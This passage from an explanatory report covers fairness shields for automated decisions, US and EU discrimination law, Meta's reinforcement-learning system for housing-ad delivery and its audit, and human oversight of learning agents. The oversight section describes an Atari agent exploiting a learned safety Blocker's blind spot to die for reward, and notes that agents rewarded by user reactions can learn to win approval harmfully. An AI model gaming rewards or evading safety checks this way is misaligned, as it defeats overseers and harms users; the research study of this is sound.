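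Eaton and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a learner and a regulator. The learner looks for the policy with the highest weighted reward, and the regulator looks for the group whose reward is furthest below the floor and gives that reward more weight. The regulator needs a solver that can find this group without listing all the others. They prove that the game approaches the best solution in a reasonable number of rounds if groups are defined by combinations of attributes and both players have solvers for their tasks.

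The solution is again a mixture of policies, which meets the floor only on average. Eaton and colleagues describe a variant that stops good results under one policy from offsetting bad results under another. Their experiment used a simpler algorithm on a small network with three groups. This algorithm is guaranteed to converge only in the limit. Visits to the groups earned 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per step, and an unconstrained agent settled in the third group. When each group had a floor of 0.04, the algorithm met it after a few iterations. Meeting this floor requires the agent to spend at least 40% of its time in the first group and 20% in the second, which lowers the best possible average from 0.3 to 0.2.

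### A shield that keeps count

The methods so far limit the average gap between groups, but the gap in a single month can still be large. Chance alone can produce gaps of 16 percentage points in a month of deliveries, as calculated in the first section. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a shield that guarantees a small gap in the actual record of decisions. For each applicant, the shield receives the applicant's group, the classifier's recommendation and the penalty for reversing it, then makes the final decision. It works without any information about how the classifier works internally.

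Suppose a company decides on 50 applicants from each of two groups, and the groups' acceptance rates may differ by at most 0.1. The classifier would accept 30 applicants from group A (60%) and 20 from group B (40%). Each reversed decision changes one group's rate by 1/50, or 0.02, so narrowing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 takes five reversals. The shield could accept five more people from group B, reject five more from group A, or combine the two.

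The difficulty is that applicants arrive one at a time, and the shield has to decide on each before seeing the next. Reversing too many early decisions is wasteful, because the gap might have closed by itself, but waiting too long can make the limit impossible to meet. Cano and colleagues solve this by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last decision. Let $v$ be the lowest expected cost of all the reversals still to come. After the last decision, $v = 0$ if the gap is within the limit and $v = \infty$ if it isn't. Before that,

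$$v(n) = \sum_{x} \theta(x)\,\min\big\{v(n_{\text{follow}}),\; c + v(n_{\text{reverse}})\big\}.$$

Here $n$ is the record so far, $x$ is a possible next applicant with their recommendation, $\theta(x)$ is the probability of $x$, and $c$ is the cost of a reversal. The other two records result from following or reversing the recommendation.

Suppose the company has made 99 decisions, accepting 30 of 50 applicants from group A and 24 of 49 from group B. If the last applicant is from group B, accepting them gives a gap of exactly 0.10 and rejecting them gives 0.12, so the shield has to accept. If the applicant is from group A, rejecting them gives a gap of about 0.098 and accepting them gives 0.118, so the shield has to reject. If the classifier recommends the opposite half the time and each reversal has a penalty of 1, then $v = 0.5$. If the company had accepted only 23 applicants from group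 B, no decision about the last applicant could meet the limit. The shield must therefore prevent that record, if necessary by reversing an earlier decision.

For 100 applicants, there are about $10^{60}$ possible histories of groups and decisions, but the gap depends only on how many people from each group have applied and how many of them the company has accepted. These four counts have about 4.6 million possible combinations. Computing the shield for demographic parity took about one second.

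This guarantee holds on every run, even if the estimate of $\theta$ is wrong, because a wrong estimate leads only to unnecessary reversals. It requires correct group labels, a number of decisions fixed in advance, and the power to overrule the classifier. It applies only at the end, so the gap may be larger after 60 applicants than after 100. For equal opportunity, the shield needs information after each decision about whether the person was qualified, even if they were rejected. A bank can't get this information for applicants it rejected, so for loans this version works only on historical data.

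### How much accuracy the counting costs

Cano and colleagues tested the shields on four standard data sets, using five ways of training the classifier and limits on the gap between groups ranging from 0.05 to 0.2. Each run had 100 decisions for demographic parity or 75 for equal opportunity. The classifiers never broke the limit with a shield, but without one they broke it in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity.

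The table shows how much accuracy classifiers trained in the ordinary way lose with an allowed gap of 0.1. Where a cell has two figures, they are for two protected attributes. The last column, calculated from the accuracies in the paper, shows the share of accuracy a classifier would lose by giving everybody a negative decision.

| Data set and attributes | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | All decisions negative |
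|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income (gender; race) | 1.9%; 1.2% | 11.7%; 11.6% | 12% |
| Bank Marketing (age) | 8.7% | 3.0% | 3% |
| COMPAS, reoffending (gender; race) | 1.8%; 1.0% | 18.4%; 18.9% | 16–17% |
| German Credit (age; gender) | 3.5%; 0.5% | 58.7%; 54.4% | 60% |

Demographic parity usually caused little loss in performance. The exception was the bank data, probably because only 2.6% of the people in it belong to the smaller age group. A run of 100 applicants typically includes two or three of them, so their acceptance rate can only jump between values such as 0, one third and one half.

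The loss of accuracy was much larger for equal opportunity, reaching about 60% on German Credit. If the losses are shares of the original accuracy, they are close to the last column on all four data sets. This suggests that the shield often met the limit by accepting hardly anyone, which makes the rates nearly equal because they are all close to zero. Raising the allowed gap to 0.2 reduced the loss on German Credit to between 25% and 38%. An employer or bank considering such a shield should check how many people it accepts as well as the gap.

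### When the decisions never end

A company that keeps hiring needs the gap in acceptance rates, counted from the first quarter, to be small at the end of every quarter. Reusing the same shield each quarter doesn't guarantee this. Suppose 90 people from group A and 10 from group B apply in the first quarter, and the company accepts them all. In the second quarter, 10 from group A and 90 from group B apply, and it rejects them all. The gap is zero in each quarter, but over both quarters the company has accepted 90% of group A and 10% of group B.

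Cano and colleagues offer three shields for this setting, each with a condition under which it provably works:

- **Repeated shield.** It uses the same shield each period and requires equal numbers from both groups in every period.
- **Fixed-band shield.** It keeps both acceptance rates within one narrow band. For a band 0.1 wide, at least ten people from each group have to appear in every period.
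- **Recomputed shield.** It plans each period anew from the whole record. It needs enough people from both groups in the record, for example 20 from each if the allowed gap is 0.1 and the current gap is zero.

The table shows how often the conditions and the limits held over ten periods of 50 decisions. The first figure in each cell is for demographic parity and the second for equal opportunity.

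| Shield | Condition held | Limit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 0%; 0% | 96%; 100% |
| Fixed-band | 44%; 4% | 83%; 56% |
| Recomputed | 100%; 50% | 100%; 100% |

The repeated shield did well even though its theorem never applied. The fixed-band shield stops intervening when its condition fails, which explains its poor results. The recomputed shield was clearly the best. With an allowed gap of 0.1, it reduced accuracy by about 0.5% to 2% for demographic parity and 2% to 14% for equal opportunity.

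These shields tend to leave the gap just below the limit, and near the limit they can switch suddenly from doing nothing to reversing every unfavourable decision. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, replace this switch with a probability that rises gradually. Suppose a website should show the advertisements of two companies equally often, and let $\mu$ be the first company's share so far. One of their functions reverses a choice that would increase the imbalance with probability

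$$\zeta(\mu) = 4\,(\mu - 0.5)^2.$$

At a share of 60%, the shield reverses 4% of such choices, and at 80% it reverses 36%.

If the underlying system chooses with a constant probability, an energy shield can be designed so that the share settles at the target in the long run. With a target of 50%, for example, the shield reverses 15% of the choices of a system that would choose the first company 65% of the time. The shield also limits the probability that the share leaves a wider band around the target before it settles, but the general formula for this limit is very cautious. For a band from 40% to 60%, it guarantees a 95% probability of being inside the band at a given moment only after about 11,800 decisions. The researchers therefore compute the exact probability for the early decisions and use the formula for the rest.

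Each shield was tested on 500 decisions for each of 18 combinations of data set, attribute and classifier. The energy shield ended with an average gap of 0.026, compared with 0.036 for the repeated shield and 0.072 for the recomputed one. The energy shield made about 25 reversals per run, about four times as many as the recomputed shield, which made six.

None of these shields solves the problem in the lending example. A parity shield would make the bank approve the same 40 loans that lowered group B's average score. The original fairness shields assume that their decisions don't affect the stream of applicants, although the method could be extended to a stream that changes. When the system's choices drift, energy shields guarantee only that the share stays within some band, not that it converges to the target.

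### Whose decision changes?

The 100th applicant in the hiring example can reasonably complain that their qualifications make no difference. The shield accepts or rejects them based only on their group and the decisions about 99 other people. An energy shield adds randomness, so two people with identical applications and timing may get different decisions.

Defenders can reply that the classifier may have made errors against people from group B, and that it makes sense to correct them where the classifier is least sure. The shield can do this if it penalizes reversals more when the classifier is confident. In their experiments, however, Cano and colleagues penalized every reversal equally. They also suggest that a shield could adjust the recommendations shown to a human expert, who then decides. This gives the applicant an individual assessment, but the guarantee then depends on the expert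 following the recommendations.

Meeting one fairness measure can also mean failing another. In the lending example, the profit-maximising bank's borrowers repay 90% of their loans in both groups. Under demographic parity, borrowers from group A still repay 90%, but those from group B repay only 63%. A loan officer who sees these figures may conclude that group B is a bad risk. *FAReL* describes the same danger in hiring, where a company might fill a quota carelessly and later use the results as an argument against the group. It proposes training many policies, each with a different compromise between performance and several fairness measures, so that the people responsible can see the compromises and choose among them.

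### What US law allows

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids both in employment. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In the hiring example, the selection rates without a shield are 40% and 60%, a ratio of 67%, which fails this test. Accepting five more people from group B raises the ratio to 83%, which passes.

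The shield may solve one legal problem but create the other. Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A shield that reverses a hiring algorithm's result because of an applicant's race would probably break this rule. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done much better. The Court held that the city needed strong evidence that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact. It is probably safer to choose a less discriminatory model before anyone applies and then use it in the same way for everyone.

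Federal rules generally prohibit lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages, so for most other loans the shield would lack the group label it needs. A lender could guess the label from names and addresses, but the guarantee would then cover the guessed groups, not the real ones.

The federal government has also retreated from disparate impact. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to make enforcing it a low priority, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove disparate impact from its lending rules. But an executive order can't repeal Title VII, and individuals can still sue. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed age-discrimination claims over Workday's hiring software to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Some states have gone in the opposite direction. In Illinois, a law in force since January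 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one.

Disability is a different case because US law can require an organisation to accommodate disabled people by treating them differently. The Americans with Disabilities Act does not let people without disabilities claim that this discriminates against them. A care-home robot that allows extra time for wheelchair users is therefore much easier to defend legally than a hiring shield that counts applicants by race.

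### What EU law allows

EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. An apparently neutral rule discriminates indirectly if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The law sets no general numerical limit on the gap between groups, so an engineer can't take the shield's threshold from a statute.

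EU law allows employers some positive action, but the Court of Justice has limited automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that required an individual assessment and allowed exceptions. A shield that forces the last decision so that the count balances looks more like the rule in *Kalanke* than one that only adjusts recommendations for a human decision-maker, which is closer to the rule in *Marschall*.

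The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of sensitive data, including ethnic origin, health and religion, though not sex or age. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This exception clearly helps an auditor who tests a model, but it is less clear whether a bank could use it to look up each applicant's ethnic origin while deciding on their loan.

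The AI Act classifies many systems for hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. Their providers will have to examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Older rules on discrimination and data protection already apply to these systems.

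## What happened when Meta used reinforcement learning against skewed ad delivery?

Researchers have mostly tested the fairness methods in the previous section on existing data sets or in simulations. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has used one on real people. In January 2023, under a legal settlement, it began using a controller trained by reinforcement learning to influence who sees housing ads in the United States. The controller made the audiences more balanced by race, but in outside tests the ads also reached fewer people for the same money.

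### How neutral targeting produces a skewed audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an ad, such as everyone within 15 miles of a city. Each time one of these people is about to see an ad, the ads aimed at that person compete in an auction. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains that the ad with the highest total value wins:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality}.$$

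The estimated action rate is a machine-learning prediction of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad.

Suppose a landlord bids 10 per click for an ad with a quality score of 0.1, and the model predicts that 3% of women and 2% of men will click. The ad is worth 0.4 when shown to a woman and 0.3 when shown to a man. If the best rival ad is always worth 0.35, the landlord's ad wins only the auctions for women, although the landlord wanted to reach men too. Competition can also skew delivery, because a housing ad with a fixed bid will go mostly to men if other advertisers bid more for women.

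Outsiders cannot see these auctions, but they can study ad delivery by buying ads. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues developed a test that used pairs of ads to separate the effect of the platform's algorithms from that of the advertiser's targeting. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test found delivery skewed by gender and race, and that later audits found similar problems with job and education ads.

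Removing sensitive data had not solved the problem. After a settlement with civil rights groups in 2019, Meta stopped advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting people by age, gender or ZIP code. It also stopped using these traits in its tool for finding people who resemble an advertiser's customers. Sapiezynski and colleagues audited the new tool in 2022 and still found demographic bias, probably because online behaviour acted as a proxy for those traits.

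### What Meta agreed to

The US government sued Meta on 21 June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* describes the suit as the department's first against algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. In the department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a $115,054 penalty and build a Variance Reduction System, which had to make the people who saw each housing ad more representative of those who could have seen it.

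"Variance" has a special meaning here. An impression is one display of an ad to one person. Let $d_g$ be the share of an ad's impressions that went to group $g$, and $e_g$ the group's share of the eligible audience. The ad's variance is

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |d_g - e_g|,$$

which is the smallest share of impressions that would have to go to different groups to make the two distributions match.

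| Group | Eligible share | Share of the ad's impressions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 32% | 12 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
| White | 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

In this invented example the differences add up to 28 points, so the variance is 14%. If the ad had 1,000 impressions, 140 of them went to the wrong groups.

The eligible share is also a share of impressions, not of people. Each eligible person counts in proportion to how many ads of any kind they saw on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. If an ad targets 100 men who each saw 300 ads and 100 women who each saw 200, the eligible audience counts as 60% male.

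In January 2023 the two sides told the court how many housing ads had to stay within the limits. The targets in the letter from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) rise in three steps, reaching these values at the end of that year.

| Size of ad | Gender within 10% | Gender within 5% | Race within 10% | Race within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | 90.2% | 78.3% | 80.1% | 56.8% |
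| More than 1,000 impressions | 91.7% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 61.0% |

Unlike the fairness shields in the previous section, these targets allow nearly one in five ads to exceed the 10% limit for race, with no cap on how far they exceed it.

### Measuring race without recording it

Users state their gender in their profiles. Meta estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and ZIP code to calculate the probability that they belong to each group. The targets therefore apply to estimated race rather than actual race. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta assigns a person to the most likely group using a threshold of 50%, so someone with a 55% probability of being Black counts the same as someone with a 95% probability.

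Meta also adds random noise to the counts, a technique known as differential privacy, so that they reveal very little about any individual. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, who built the system at Meta, explain that it counts impressions in batches of $k$ and adds separate noise to each batch. For one common kind of noise, the standard deviation is

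$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

where smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give more privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $\sigma$ is about 6.2 impressions.

This noise matters most for small ads. If each batch has 15 impressions, as in Meta's illustration, the accumulated noise in the number of women has a standard deviation of about 28 after 20 batches, or 300 impressions. That is 9% of the impressions, almost as large as the 10% limit. After 15,000 impressions it is only 1.3%. The real noise may be larger or smaller, because Meta's documentation gives neither $k$ nor $\varepsilon$, as Imana and colleagues point out.

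### Raising and lowering bids

The controller decides on one housing ad and one viewer at a time. Its state consists of a user embedding, built from the person's past behaviour on Meta's platforms without gender or race as an input, and the direction of the ad's current variance. In a controller for gender, the direction shows whether women have received too few or too many impressions so far, but not by how much. In a controller for race, it shows the same for each of the four groups.

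In the simpler version, the controller either raises the ad's bid or leaves it alone. Its reward at the end of a batch is the number of impressions that went to under-served groups minus the number that went to over-served groups, plus noise. If women are under-served and a batch of 15 impressions goes to nine women and six men, the reward is $9 - 6 = 3$ before noise.

The controller receives no data on which of the 15 impressions earned a point. Its neural network gives each embedding a score, and training adjusts the network until the 15 scores add up to roughly the reward. Over many batches, embeddings typical of women get higher scores. If an embedding suggests a 70% probability that the viewer is a woman, the ideal score is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. Because this is above zero, the controller raises the bid.

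The system can therefore work only if embeddings partly reveal gender and race, and Meta acknowledges that they probably correlate with these traits. The same proxies that help skew ad delivery also let Meta correct the skew without storing anyone's race.

All of this training happens offline. A simulator replays logged auctions and raises bids at random, and the network learns from the results. Timmaraju and colleagues also add a mirrored copy of each batch, with the under-served and over-served groups swapped, so that the network trains on both situations equally often. The policy then stays fixed while it runs.

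Timmaraju and colleagues note that the problem resembles a contextual bandit, the one-step form of reinforcement learning described earlier, because a raised bid doesn't affect who opens Facebook next and the measured variance changes only at the end of a batch. The controller can therefore choose the action with the higher immediate reward, and the researchers consider standard algorithms that plan ahead unnecessarily complex here. This means the system ignores delayed effects, such as a change in which ads people click on later. Delayed effects of this kind made fair loans harmful in the previous section.

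### The vote between gender and race

Each attribute has its own controller. The two have equal weight, and the system raises the bid only when both signal a raise. Suppose an ad has reached too few women and too few Black users. For a viewer who is probably a white woman, the gender controller signals a raise but the race controller does not, so the bid stays the same. The system raises the bid only for viewers who are probably Black women. Timmaraju and colleagues tried giving more weight to the attribute with the larger variance, but equal weights worked best.

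A raise multiplies the part of the total value that comes from the bid. In the landlord example, this part is 0.2 for a man, and the ad would need a multiplier of 1.25 to tie with the rival ad. The system uses a fixed multiplier rather than calculating one for each auction, and it is large enough that it would have put a housing ad first in about 40% of past auctions.

A second version lowers the bid whenever the first would leave it unchanged, using a multiplier that would have put the ad last about 85% of the time. Lowering is thus the stronger of the two actions, and a tied vote apparently triggers it too. This may be one reason the system reduces the number of people who see an ad.

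### Meta's own tests

Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions in the simulator and then for two weeks on Meta's real ad system. The table shows how much each version reduced the share of housing ads outside the 10% limit, among ads with at least 300 impressions.

| Version | Gender, simulation | Gender, online | Race, simulation | Race, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
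| Raise and lower | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

The online results are strong evidence that the method works on real auctions, but they are clearly worse than the simulated ones. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra computing infrastructure a live system needs and to a simulator that doesn't fully reproduce real auctions. The reductions are also relative, so if 40% of ads had been outside the limit for race before, about 18% would still have been outside it afterwards.

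Race was harder than gender in every test. It has four groups instead of two, and Meta has to estimate it.

### An audit with 36 pairs of ads

Imana and colleagues tested the system using only the tools available to any advertiser. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switched the system on, and once without the label. Each run lasted 24 hours and had a budget of $20. Because Meta may reject real housing ads that lack the label, they used six non-housing ads: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

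Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who saw an ad, so the researchers inferred it from where the ad was shown. They built their audiences from North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, taking Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others. With six ads, two attributes and three audiences, they had 36 pairs.

In all 18 tests for race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of them it fell below 5%. The variance for gender changed less because it was already under 5% without the system in 15 of the 18 tests.

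One step in this calculation is partly circular. Imana and colleagues couldn't see the eligible shares that Meta uses, so they estimated them from average delivery with the system on, which assumes that the system works. This gave 42% Black and 58% white, although the voter lists were evenly split. They then checked which people on the lists Meta had matched to an account, and found that 43% were Black and 57% were white. This agreement makes the result for race much more convincing.

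With the system on, ads also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12%, although Meta's paper had noted that adjusting this kind of multiplier does not necessarily change what an advertiser pays, since the price also depends on competing ads. The two ads in a pair went to separate audiences, so differences in competition may have affected the results for individual pairs. Campaigns of $20 may also not represent large ones.

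Meta had also promised to extend the system to employment and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. Imana and colleagues tested this with the hair product ad on three audiences. Without the system, Black users received 60% to 65% of the ad's impressions. With a housing label they received 43% to 44%, but with an employment or credit label they still received 55% to 60%, and the variance stayed above 10%. The test used only one ad, but the difference between the housing label and the other two was large and appeared in all three audiences.

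### What the targets leave out

Several of the audit's criticisms apply to the settlement itself and would hold even if Meta met every target.

The variance is calculated from impressions rather than the number of people reached. If 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women each account for 100 impressions. If each gender also makes up half of the eligible audience, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men as women have seen the ad. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached.

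The targets count ads, not impressions, so an ad with a million impressions counts the same as one with a thousand. Imana and colleagues illustrated the possible effect with almost 33,000 political ads that had 1.3 billion impressions. If the 19% of ads that are allowed to exceed the 10% limit for race were the largest ones, they would account for 79% of all impressions. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for small and large ads.

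They don't show that Meta exempted large ads, and the system's design makes the opposite more likely. A large ad has more batches, so there is less relative noise and the system has more chances to correct a skew. Meta expected more difficulty with small ads. But the targets would have allowed Meta to exempt large ones.

**Levelling down** means making groups equal by taking from the better-off group without giving more to the other. Suppose an apartment ad reaches 600 men and 400 women, each once, and the eligible audience is half men and half women. Showing it to 200 fewer men reduces the variance from 10% to zero, but no additional women see the ad. In the audit, the hair product ad reached fewer people in both compared groups in four of six tests. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that the total number of impressions not fall.

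Meta's paper raises a different objection, about the goal of equal distribution. The eligible audience includes people who are not looking for a home, and interest may differ between groups. An ad shown to somebody who doesn't want it displaces one that might have been more useful, perhaps for a job. But Meta infers interest from past behaviour, which may itself reflect unequal opportunities. Imana and colleagues propose letting users switch off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads.

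### Four budgets instead of one

To test whether the higher cost was inevitable, Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed at Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared them with one $20 campaign that used Meta's system. In 36 comparisons, the four campaigns together nearly always reached more people in each group, at a lower cost per person.

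This is good evidence that fairer delivery doesn't have to reduce an ad's reach, but split budgets aren't ready to serve as a replacement. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, and the number of campaigns grows quickly with the number of attributes. Most advertisers don't know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to divide the budget using its own estimates. Explicitly sorting people by estimated race could raise the disparate treatment problem described in the previous section.

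### Who checks, and for how long

Under the settlement, an independent reviewer had to check Meta's figures every four months. Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, with the government's consent. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, lists five Guidehouse reports up to the end of 2024. Imana and colleagues object that Guidehouse only recalculated the variance from totals that Meta supplied. The firm ran no test ads and received no data on costs, so it could not have detected the fall in reach.

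The system also covers only race and sex, while the Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin as well. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, criticises the system for ignoring traits such as disability and national origin, and combinations of traits. For example, an ad could meet its targets for both race and sex and still reach very few Black women.

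The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026, and the court could enforce it only until then. It is unclear whether the parties extended it or whether Meta still runs the system. If the settlement ended on schedule, any correction of housing ads is now voluntary, as it already was for employment and credit ads, where the audit found little effect.

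## What do human feedback and human intervention add?

Meta and the US government could set a limit on skewed ad delivery because they could write the skew as a formula. Nobody has a formula for advice that makes a troubled person worse, but people often recognise such advice when they read it. Shields and statistical tests need a decision about what counts as harm, which they cannot make themselves. Human judgement can therefore supply that decision, including for harm that nobody listed in advance.

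A person can stop an agent before it takes an unsafe action, or label its behaviour as safe or unsafe. Developers can also use the reactions of an agent's users as its reward, but this is much riskier because the agent can learn to win approval in ways that harm users.

### Stopping the agent

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch a learning agent and block every action that would cause a catastrophe. The person substituted a safe action, and the agent received a penalty. This works like a post-shield, with a person in place of the model. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it permanently replaced the person.

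They tried this on three Atari video games, which they slowed down while the person was watching. Without oversight, the agent caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| *Space Invaders* | Shooting one's own barriers | No catastrophes |
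| *Road Runner* | Losing a life on the first level | One death per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without oversight |

*Road Runner* was harder partly because an agent can score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the easy first level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It waited in the top right corner until its pursuer, the Coyote, killed it. The Blocker did not prevent this, presumably because the scene looked unlike its training examples. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

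Training pushes the agent towards any mistake in a learned shield that earns reward, much as the adversary in Go found KataGo's mistakes. A proven shield does not have this weakness.

A penalty without a Blocker did not work either, as agents that received only the penalty after the person left never stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, even an agent that had mastered the game attempted a catastrophe about every hundred games. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers turned off learning and made the agent always choose its most probable action. They conclude that the agent kept forgetting how bad the action was, which is a good reason to leave a shield on after training.

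### The price of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's working time as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where $t$ is the time per observation, $N$ is the number of catastrophic actions the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations per example. In *Pong*, $t$ was 0.8 seconds, $N$ was 120 and $\rho$ was 166, which gives about 4.4 hours.

Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Starting with such an agent, the researchers would have needed 110 days without a break to collect the same 120 examples for one very simple rule. Supervision therefore takes more human time as the agent becomes safer. It also becomes harder to do well, because few people could stay alert for a dangerous action that occurs about once in 22 hours.

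People also react slowly. If a nurse with a stop button takes 0.8 seconds to react, the care-home robot travelling at 2 metres per second needs 4.4 metres of free space in front of a walking resident, compared with 2.6 metres for the automatic reaction time of 0.2 seconds. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent. A loan officer can hold a doubtful decision for a day, but nobody can supervise a fast robot arm this way.

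One suggestion is to call a person only when the agent approaches danger or an unfamiliar situation. This would save a lot of labour, but the program that decides when to call must then never miss a new kind of danger.

### Robots that learn from corrections

Recent robotics research uses human intervention mainly to teach skills faster. In HIL-SERL, a method that several newer systems use as a benchmark, a person takes over the robot in real time and the corrected movements become training data, as *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) notes that each mistake by a real robot hand with many joints takes up robot time and requires a reset and attention to the hardware.

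In *DexHiL* (2026), people correct a robot hand when it is about to fail. After three rounds, the robot extracted a tissue in 19 of 20 trials (95%), compared with 15 of 20 (75%) for a policy trained only on recorded data. With so few trials, the difference could be partly luck.

Automation is also replacing some human intervention. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real robot arm, and an 8.6% higher average success rate. These figures measure labour and skill, and a robot that needs less correction when folding towels is not necessarily safer for people nearby. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), keeps a human override as an external safety layer.

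A human takeover can even create a hazard. *ROVE* (2026) cites evidence that a mismatch at the moment of takeover can make a robot hand jump abruptly. It also treats human corrections of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad examples, because these robots are hard to control remotely.

### Yes-or-no answers between episodes

A person who labels actions afterwards doesn't have to react in time to stop them. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) describes SABRE, an algorithm that needs only "safe" or "unsafe" labels, collected between episodes. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent never takes an unsafe action, even during training.

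SABRE starts with a set of candidate safety rules and repeats four steps:

1. Discard every candidate that contradicts an answer received so far.
2. Allow only policies whose actions are safe under all the remaining candidates, plus one policy already known to be safe, such as standing still.
3. Among the allowed policies, train one to reach situations in which the remaining candidates disagree about some action.
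4. Run this policy, then ask a person about the disputed actions.

When little disagreement is left, the algorithm trains an allowed policy for the real reward.

Suppose the care-home robot may drive at full speed only if the nearest resident is far enough away, and it has to learn how far that is. Staff have said that full speed is safe at 4 metres and unsafe at 1 metre. The threshold must lie somewhere in between, so the robot drives slowly whenever the gap is under 4 metres. It has no reason to ask about a gap of 5 metres. When it slowly passes a resident at 2.5 metres, it records the scene and later asks staff whether full speed would have been safe there. If they say yes, it can drive at full speed whenever the gap is at least 2.5 metres, without ever having tested full speed at the distances in doubt.

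Choosing questions this way saves labour. In the theorem, the number of episodes grows at least in proportion to the accuracy required of the final policy, but the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of that accuracy. In a small artificial world with five steps per episode, SABRE took no unsafe actions in 7,000 episodes and asked about roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. An ordinary algorithm took many unsafe actions before reaching a similar reward.

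SABRE's guarantee holds only if the set of candidate rules includes a correct one, the starting policy is safe, and every answer is right. The last condition is very hard for people to meet. If the true threshold is 2 metres and a tired nurse marks 1.5 metres as safe, SABRE discards the correct rule, and the robot may drive past residents at full speed from 1.5 metres away. Saunders and colleagues found enough labelling mistakes in a simple video game to matter. For a robot with only cameras, it would also be very hard to write a set of rules that is certain to include the right one.

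### Learning what counts as harm

The answers of a language model are too varied for such a set of rules, so developers train other networks to imitate human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns scores that explain their choices. If answers A and B have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

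$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

An advantage of one point corresponds to a probability of 73%.

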